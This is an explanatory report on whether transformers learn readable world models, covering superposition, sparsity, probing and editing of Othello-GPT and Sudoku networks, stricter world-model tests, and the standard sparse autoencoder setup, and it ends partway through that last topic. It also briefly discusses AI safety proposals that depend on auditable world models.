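# Sparse neural networks and human-readable world models: what transformer interpretability research shows

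## What is a world model in a neural network, and what makes one readable?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. One open question is whether a network that has learned to predict some process (a board game, a traffic scene, English prose) contains a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and rules of that process that the network uses to make its predictions. Even if it does, people may not be able to read it. Much recent work on reading such models relies on sparsity, which means forcing most of a network's weights, internal links or activity to be exactly zero.

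Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. A neural network might instead rely on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of unconnected rules of thumb that happen to give good answers. It can be hard to tell from a network's outputs which of the two it has. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, whereas a network with a consistent street map could have routed around the closures.

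### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most of the networks in this report are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that suits people who want to study their individual parts.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and changes only by adding to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

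A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind, the attention layer, moves information between tokens using several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at token $i$ with the key at every token $j$ up to and including $i$ by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then computes the weighted average of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of token $i$. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head copies values from. In "Ann lost her keys", a head might match a query at "her" to a key at "Ann" and copy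 the information in the value at "Ann".

The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds a multiple of it to each entry in the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

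GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 pairs of these layers, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, and none of them is a designated place for facts about the world. If a transformer has a world model, it consists of patterns in these vectors and matrices. The residual stream also has far fewer entries than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so after 25 pairs in a 50-pair transformer, as Elhage and colleagues point out, about 100 neurons for every entry could already have written to it.

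### What counts as a world model

There is no agreed definition of a world model. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) says the phrase "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object". It distinguishes three things: a predictor, which gives what is likely to happen next; a representation, which compresses observations into usable variables; and a causal model, which also covers what would happen if someone intervened.

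The most useful criteria for looking inside a network come from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is the living room, an observation function $\alpha$ (the camera) turns it into input $X$, and the network turns $X$ into motor commands $Y$. Cut the network in the middle, so that $f_1$ takes the input to a vector of activations $Z$ and $f_2$ takes $Z$ to the output. The candidate world model $M$ is the robot's position on a floor plan. $Z$ contains $M$ if two routes from the living room to the floor plan agree:

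$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

On the left, $\varphi$ describes the room directly as a floor plan. On the right, the camera takes a picture, the first half of the network processes it, and a decoding map $g$ extracts the position from the activations. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to be simple. Typically $g$ is linear, and $\varphi$ is something a person could describe. Without that restriction the definition is empty, because one could pick any $g$ and call its output the model.

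Li and colleagues then add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple map can compute it directly from the input. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social structure. A linear map of the world inside a language model may therefore owe much to the data. A world model is *emergent* if it is not already contained in the output, which excludes a representation of sentiment in a network trained to label sentiment. It is *causal* if the second half of the network uses it, so that changing $M$ changes the output as $M$ would predict. It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

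The "sentiment neuron" illustrates these conditions. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron is a causal model of one aspect of the world, the writer's mood, but a very incomplete one, because mood alone does not determine the next character.

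These criteria do not include good performance. A lookup table can predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly, but calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. In practice the two routes agree only approximately, which Li and colleagues allow. The world model then explains part of the network's behaviour, and rules of thumb may explain the rest.

Their definition covers the state of the world but deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, which other definitions require. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires an internal model of hidden state, of how observations arise from it, and of how it changes under an agent's actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise lists state, evolution over time and relevance to action. Those requirements suit robots. For a transformer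 that only predicts the next move in a game or the next position of an object, it is enough to show that the network represents the state and the rules by which it changes, and that its predictions depend on them.

### Decodable, used, understood

People who report a world model in a network may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the information can be decoded, that the network uses it, or that a person can understand it.

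Researchers usually decode a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from them, such as the contents of a board square. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in a simple form. With thousands of activations, some linear map will match some simple aspect of the world by chance. $Z$ may also have two parts, one containing a perfect map of the world that $f_2$ doesn't use and the other supplying everything it does use. To check for chance matches, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first half of the network with a random function and training the same kind of probe on the result. If that probe does as well, the original probe's success is not evidence that the network learned to represent the fact.

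To show that a network uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it and see how the output changes. They can overwrite an activation with a chosen value, as with the sentiment neuron, or ablate part of the network by replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average, or by setting a weight to zero. When replacing an activation, the average is often better than zero, since the unit's activation may rarely be zero.

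Researchers also use ablation to isolate a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) define the parts of a circuit as finely as the architecture allows. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a read from or write to a single entry of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. They count a circuit as sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it. They count it as necessary if the behaviour breaks down when they ablate only the circuit.

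A part of a network is readable when a person can state what it represents or does and correctly predict behaviour from that statement. The definition requires prediction because it is easy to put a plausible label on a neuron after looking at a few examples. A decodable, causal world model can fail this test. A researcher might decode the board from the activations, edit it, and see the predicted moves change accordingly, yet not know how the network worked out the board from the list of moves. A part can also be readable without belonging to any world model, such as a neuron that fires on quotation marks.

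### Superposition

Trying to read a network by noting what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

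The leading explanation, though disputed, is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. The colours are 120 degrees apart, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and blue at $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. Neither neuron stands for a single colour. The first is at $1$ for red and $-0.5$ for both green and blue, while the second is at $0$ for red, $0.87$ for green and $-0.87$ for blue.

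We can read the colours back by taking the dot product of the neurons' state with each direction. If only red is fully on, the readings are 1 for red and $-0.5$ for each of the others. Those two false readings are called interference, and ReLU removes them because they are negative. If red and green are both fully on, the neurons hold $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$, which after ReLU gives the right two colours at half strength. If all three are fully on, the vectors cancel and white becomes indistinguishable from black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a subtler collision, in which a dark red with red, green and blue at $(1/3, 0, 0)$ and a salmon at $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$ both map to the point $(1/3, 0)$. If at most two colours can be on at a time, every collision disappears because each point corresponds to exactly one mixture, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

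So the scheme works when few concepts are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds it unprompted. They had a tiny network squeeze five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and reconstruct them with

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where the columns of $W$ are the features' directions and $b$ is an offset that can suppress small false readings. When the features were all present all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it had no means of filtering out the interference.

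Real networks have far more room than this. The largest overlap among three unit vectors in a plane is at least 0.5, but in 10,000 dimensions the minimum is about 0.01, even for vastly more vectors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that when $n$ on-or-off features have well-spread directions in $d$ dimensions, the readout can identify the active ones with high probability if up to the order of $d/\log n$ are active. The limit they prove for a guarantee covering every possible combination is of order $\sqrt{d}$, for the most evenly spread directions. Language seems comfortably sparse enough, since most tokens have nothing to do with any given person, place or chemical. Still, these results are about toy networks and idealised features, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

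### Three places to impose sparsity

If the hypothesis is right, a dense model (an ordinary network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero) is a noisy, compressed copy of a much larger sparse network in which every concept has its own neuron. Researchers expected sparsity to help because it might give them the larger network directly. The word "sparse" also describes concepts that seldom occur. Their rarity makes superposition useful to a model, and sparse networks are an attempt to undo that superposition.

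Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train a model that has none, search an ordinary model for the directions that represent its concepts, or change the training to make that search easier. In their toy networks, penalizing activations was enough to remove superposition, but it made reconstruction worse. They expected removing superposition to substantially reduce the performance of a serious language model, because superposition in effect lets a model act like a larger one.

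Researchers impose sparsity in three places and usually measure it with L0, the number of nonzero entries in a set of weights or activations.

| Where | What the constraint does | What it may let a person read |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections | The steps of a computation, traced connection by connection |
| Attention links | Each token or object may receive information from only a few others | Which objects influence which at a given moment |
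| Activations | Only a few neurons or features are active on any one input | Which concepts are present in that input |

Gao and colleagues work on the weights. In their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron that can connect to only a handful of entries in the residual stream is a poor place to smear a concept across many of them, so training has a reason to keep concepts apart. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any given token, do not count as sparse in this sense, since nearly all of those weights are nonzero.)

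Sparse attention addresses a different problem, which is that softmax gives every token some positive share of attention. Information can leak through the small shares, and the token with the largest share may not be the true cause. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) makes each link between tokens either on or off and penalizes every link that is on. Two billiard balls should then be linked when they are about to collide but not when they are far apart.

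The main tool for sparse activations is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. It doesn't change the original model, so it is a version of the after-the-fact search that Elhage and colleagues described. Gao and colleagues combine sparse weights with sparse activations by holding about three quarters of the activations in their weight-sparse models at zero.

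None of this guarantees a readable result. Limiting a neuron's connections restricts how many things it can depend on, but it may still respond to something people have no word for.

### Why AI safety researchers want readable world models

Part of the interest in readable world models comes from AI safety proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, in the best case a proof. The scheme combines a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, so people must be able to trust the model and, ideally, understand it well enough to justify that trust.

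Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have already built. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law, and level 5 needs no world model because it requires safety in all possible worlds. An ordinary transformer trained to predict its surroundings belongs at level 1. Making its internals readable could begin the kind of audit that level 3 requires. However, an audited model would also have to predict the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues' criteria don't cover.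 Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of something as complicated as human behaviour may be unable to be both readable and highly accurate.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on an AI alignment forum, goes further and argues that people could align an advanced AI if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. They could find the concept they care about in the world model, such as human values or willingness to accept correction, and define the AI's objective in terms of it, instead of relying on crude measurable stand-ins as they do today. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-making part on top of it. The essay expects the world model to be the easiest part to read, because many other parts of the system have to draw on it, so its contents should be in a consistent format.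 Efficient ways of dividing the world into concepts may also be much the same for machines and people (the "natural abstraction hypothesis").

Commenters objected that knowing a system's world model does not reveal its goals. Two agents with the same world model but different goals will act differently. The essay's author agreed that having the concept of a paperclip does not make something a paperclip-maximiser, but answered that the plan was to build a different agent on the world model, with a goal its designers had chosen. That answer concedes the objection for any system already running, since even a perfectly readable world model would not show whether such a system was safe. It also depends heavily on the world model being complete. Another commenter noted that the world model may contain several approximations of a concept like human values, with nothing to indicate which is right,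 and that training may leave out some ways of seeing the world altogether.

The plan also needs a world model that can be separated cleanly from the rest of the network. A later forum post, *Research Agenda*, proposes building a separate one from the start, an "inert" model with no goal-directed agent on top, but grants that whatever process optimised it so strongly could itself be dangerous. The earlier essay's author gave theoretical reasons for expecting a separable world model, but conceded that the language models of the time did not seem to hold theirs as a single, separate module. Researchers had edited one such language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It answered questions about the tower accordingly, but did not mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. If the model kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the tower should have come up there too.

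## Do ordinary transformers learn world models?

Some ordinary, dense transformers learn world models. The clearest cases are small ones trained on board games and puzzles, because researchers can compute the true state after every move and compare it with the network's activations. Any sparse model has to improve on what researchers can already read from these dense models.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. On each move, a player must place a disc so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of their own discs. The player then flips the discs in that line to their own colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, often because of a move several squares away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes real computation.

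In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Each of its 60 tokens stands for the square where a player places a disc (nobody plays on the four centre squares). The lists leave out the colours, the captures and which squares are neighbours. Othello-GPT has 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 entries. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

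They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but still got about 26% wrong on the random network. The trained network seemed to represent the board in a nonlinear form.

To test whether the network used the board state decoded by the probe, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its computation. They compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's top $N$ predictions. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average. Without the edit, the same comparison gave 2.68. The method worked at least as well on boards that no legal game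 can produce (0.06 errors), which the network can't have memorized.

### Reading and editing one square

The representation had seemed tangled because of what the earlier probes were trained to read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

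An early position shows how such a probe works. Suppose black opens at C5 (letters are rows, numbers are columns), which captures the white disc at D5. The middle of the board now looks like this, with white to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | · | · | · | · |
| C | · | · | ● | · |
| D | · | ● | ● | · |
| E | · | ○ | ● | · |
| F | · | · | · | · |

For white, the disc at E4 is "mine" and the other four are "yours". The probe for D5 has three directions, each a vector of 512 numbers, and takes the dot product of each with the residual stream. If the resulting scores are $-2$ for mine, $5$ for yours and $-1$ for empty, softmax gives a 99.7% probability for yours, the correct label.

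To edit the board, we add a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}$$

If $w_{\text{mine}}$ has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two directions, then $\alpha = 10$ raises the score for mine from $-2$ to $8$ and doesn't change the others. The probe now gives a 95% probability that D5 is mine. Nanda and colleagues applied this edit at every layer. Editing too few layers didn't work, perhaps because later layers can still use the output of earlier ones.

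The network's predictions then show whether the edit mattered. On the real board, white can play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white, C6 would capture nothing and become illegal, while B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. After the edit, a network that uses the board should therefore have B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5 as its top five predictions, even though no real game can reach this position. In the experiment, again over 1,000 positions, flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

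The "mine"/"yours" encoding also explains why linear probes for black and white failed. If white replies at C4, the disc at C5 stays black, but it changes from "yours" to "mine" because it is now black's turn. Its direction in the activations reverses with every move. A linear probe has to assign "black" a single direction, and the reversals cancel out over a whole game. A nonlinear probe can combine the "mine" direction with whose turn it is, which is probably how the earlier nonlinear probes succeeded.

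By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set out earlier, this is a good example of a world model. The board is not in the output, no linear map of the moves gives the colours, a random network doesn't contain them in this form, and editing them changes the predictions as expected. The evidence is weaker for empty squares, since a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared. The result also doesn't depend on one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested several language models with different probing methods, and later work counts it as a replication.

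### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't replay the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has 8 layers.

Nanda and colleagues traced part of the Othello network's computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to the current position, and after that step alone a probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Linear directions in the network's activations also represent which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted one of these directions, the network's predictions mostly changed to match a board on which the corresponding disc had not flipped.

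They also found that from about move 30 onward, the legal moves often became correct at an earlier layer than the whole board did, which doesn't fit a simple account in which the network works out the board first and then the moves. This held even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may have a cruder way to find them. Yet editing the board late in the game still worked (0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the edit), so the network apparently has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

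Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that the network works out the state of the board using many separate rules, each confined to a small part of it. For example, one neuron in an early layer roughly implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as the opponent's. The rule does not check the colours of the discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this in the network's estimate of a single square, which rose and fell several times across the layers. They could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

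This objection counts against the idea that Othello-GPT applies a general rule of capture everywhere. It is often taken to show more than that, but the model still has an accurate internal representation of the board and uses it. A commenter on the post added that a large set of local rules might be close to the best that any network of this design can do, since it has few layers in which to apply a general rule repeatedly but many neurons to store special cases.

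Local rules are also useful to a human reader if someone can list them. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each tree was at most four questions deep. A tree that predicts the neuron's activation well can be rewritten as a rule. A typical rule would be "C1 is empty, D2 is the opponent's and E3 is mine", which is the condition for a capture along a diagonal. In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

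Singh and colleagues tested these rules in two ways. They first replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activations sharply reduced performance. Then, for each square, they chose two different patterns of discs that make it a legal move, and set the neurons for one pattern to zero. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell to under a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions that had this pattern, and in 8% of those that had only the other one. So the trees pick out the right neurons, but in about two-thirds of the positions with the first pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability by some route the trees had missed. One such route may be a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and follow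 no local rule.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for signs of Othello's rules in Othello-GPT's activations after illegal moves. They studied three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing where nothing is captured, and playing out of turn. Linear probes at layer 5 separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished the three kinds of violation. The network is trained to output legal moves, so it's not very surprising that probes can decode legality. It's more interesting that they can distinguish the violations, because training provides no labels for them.

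They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how much the activations change from each turn to the next, and compares the four changes starting at a suspect move with the four before it. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranks the illegal move higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the features of the best of eight sparse autoencoders raised this to 75%. The detector is too weak to rely on for any single move. Cao and colleagues did not edit these activations, so it remains open whether the network uses them to apply the rules.

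### A Sudoku network without cells

The Othello network kept a separate record for each square, but a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its state differently. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a dense 8-layer network on written-out solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, except for a few that mark where the solver made a guess or took one back. The network correctly solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

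Probes that predicted which digit a cell holds never exceeded 80% accuracy. Kniazev and Fijalkow then probed for whether a given digit appears in a given row, column or 3-by-3 box. They used 243 probes, one for each of the 9 digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and these probes made no errors in the middle layers.

Probes for whether a digit could still go in a cell were perfect too, and their geometry shows why. The digit 3 can go in an empty cell only if 3 is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If the network has directions $r$, $c$ and $b$ for 3 already being in the row, column and box, then the direction for "3 can go here" should be about $-(r + c + b)$. If those three directions have equal length and are at right angles, two cells in the same row but different boxes share one term out of three, so the cosine between their "3 can go here" directions should be $1/3$.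 The cosine should be $2/3$ for cells that share both a row and a box, and 0 for cells that share nothing. The measured averages were about 0.33, 0.65 and 0.

Adding up facts about a filled cell's row, column and box is not enough to determine which digit the cell holds. A solver doesn't need that information to choose the next placement, because a filled cell matters only for the digits it rules out in other cells.

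The network uses these directions. At 300 positions where it was about to place a digit, Kniazev and Fijalkow overwrote the three relevant directions to indicate that the digit was already in that row, column and box. At layer 4, the score for the placement fell from about 17 to $-8$. The top prediction changed in over 99% of cases, and in 73% of them the new prediction was a valid placement elsewhere on the grid.

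The same network contains some unusually readable neurons. In the last MLP layer, 91 of the 3,456 neurons each fire only when one particular cell is a "naked single", an empty cell with only one digit left that fits. Every cell has at least one of these neurons, and ten have two. Each neuron favors its cell over others on the grid by raising the scores of all nine digits there by nearly the same amount. Earlier layers have already put the correct digit ahead of the other eight for that cell in 98.8% of cases. On boards with two naked singles, Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated the neuron for the one the network was about to fill. That cell's probability dropped by 0.59, while the other cell's score hardly changed.

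So a dense network can develop monosemantic neurons with a clear function without being trained to have them. But the training data made a detector for naked singles useful constantly, because the program that wrote the solutions always fills in every naked single before it tries anything harder. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not work out how the network handles harder placements, or how its attention heads come to read from particular rows, columns and boxes. They also studied only one network.

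### Two sets of rules in one network

Real training data comes from many processes at once. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studied a small version of this by training networks the size of Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of two games. The games included three variants of Othello. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a captured line are turned over. In DelFlank, captured discs leave the board and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Iago keeps the standard rules but shuffles the tokens, so that each one stands for a different square.

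The network mostly reused one internal board for both games instead of keeping separate ones. When Chawla and colleagues edited the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, the edits worked nearly as well as with the matching probe. With Iago, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but rotating the whole space raised this to 0.98. The same procedure gave only 0.68 for random directions. Applying a single rotation to the activations partway through a standard game made the network predict the right moves for Iago, and this worked at every layer except the last.

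Sharing a board representation causes a problem when the same moves are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board, as can happen. The best prediction is then a blend of the two games' legal moves, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this to a small circuit that runs from the layer 4 MLP through one attention head in layer 5 to the layer 5 MLP. The first part of the circuit is active for exactly those squares where the two games imply different discs.

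They pushed the circuit's activations in either direction and measured the standard game's share of the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the games. That share started at 0.48, rose to 0.68 when they pushed one way, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed the other way. When they ablated the circuit, the network's probability on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but its probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Someone who tested the ablated network on ordinary positions might well conclude that the circuit did little.

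The mixture of standard Othello and DelFlank gave a different result. Random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in standard Othello past about the twelfth move. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer move sequences that were legal in both games, probes could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had learned both games nearly perfectly, yet it lacked the DelFlank board on these inputs, which were very rare in training. A dense network's world model can therefore hold for only some inputs, and testing a probe on typical games would not reveal this.

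### Maps and orbits that don't add up

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests for world models are too easy. For example, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no model of the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

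Two stricter tests have been proposed for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should recognize which continuations are possible from one state but not the other. The tests use continuations that can be several moves long because two states may allow the same next moves and differ only later.

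Vafa and colleagues trained the network that gave directions in Manhattan. It learned from turn-by-turn routes on a map with 4,580 intersections, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, but it failed both tests. They also reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, and did the same for networks trained on other kinds of route. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

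The table below gives the scores for three Manhattan networks and two versions of Othello-GPT, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often each network still produced a valid route or game when 10% of its moves were replaced with other legal moves.

| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid after 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
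| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The Othello-GPT trained on random games, which all the probing work above relies on, passes this test. The one trained on expert games fails completely, although Li, Hopkins and colleagues could still read its board with nonlinear probes at an error rate of about 9%. Random play reaches many positions that sensible play would not, so shortcuts that depend on sensible play don't work. Human text is much more like expert games than random legal moves, so the most quoted success in this field may make dense language models look better at learning world models than they are.

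*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a network relies on when it learns a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that had based its predictions on Newtonian mechanics should learn this easily, since the force follows from the masses and the distance: $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

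Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello by training networks further to output the whole board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They conclude that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This can be reconciled with probes that are right 99.6% of the time, because the two methods measure different things. A probe detects what is already in the network without changing it, while further training changes the network and shows which parts of what it has learned are easiest to build on. A network can represent the board and use it to predict moves without generalising from it to a new task.

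How to read the orbit result also depends on what one expected to find. The simulation omits the planets' pull on each other, so every planet follows a fixed ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse without representing any force, as Kepler did before Newton. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that transformers learn the Newtonian model when three general preferences are built into their design: nearby positions should have similar representations, motion should be continuous, and the next position should depend on recent ones. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so nothing in the encoding showed that token 3,000 is next to token 3,001. None of the three preferences is a form of weight sparsity, though the last one limits how far back attention can reach.

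The harder problem in reading a dense network may be knowing what form its representations take. In Othello and Sudoku, researchers found the network's representation of the board by guessing its form and checking the guess against the true board. The obvious guess was wrong both times, which they could tell because they knew the true board and the network played too well not to be representing it somehow. For a model of English prose, there is no known answer to check against, so if a probe fails, it may be impossible to tell whether the network lacks the concept or represents it in a form nobody has thought to try.

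## Can sparse features extracted from a dense transformer reveal its world model?

Sparse features extracted from ordinary transformers have revealed most of an Othello board and the passages of a maze, and switching these features on or off has changed the networks' predictions. But the features rarely match the facts a person would have listed beforehand, and training the feature extractor twice on the same network can produce quite different features.

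Sparse autoencoders are appealing because, unlike with probes, researchers don't have to guess the form of a representation before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features from the transformer's activations without labels, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a vector $x$ of activations, usually from the residual stream, using a dictionary of features that is several times larger than the number of activations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, set out the standard version. An encoder first computes how active each feature is:

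$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

A decoder then adds the features up again:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, with length 1, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make a loss small, typically

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

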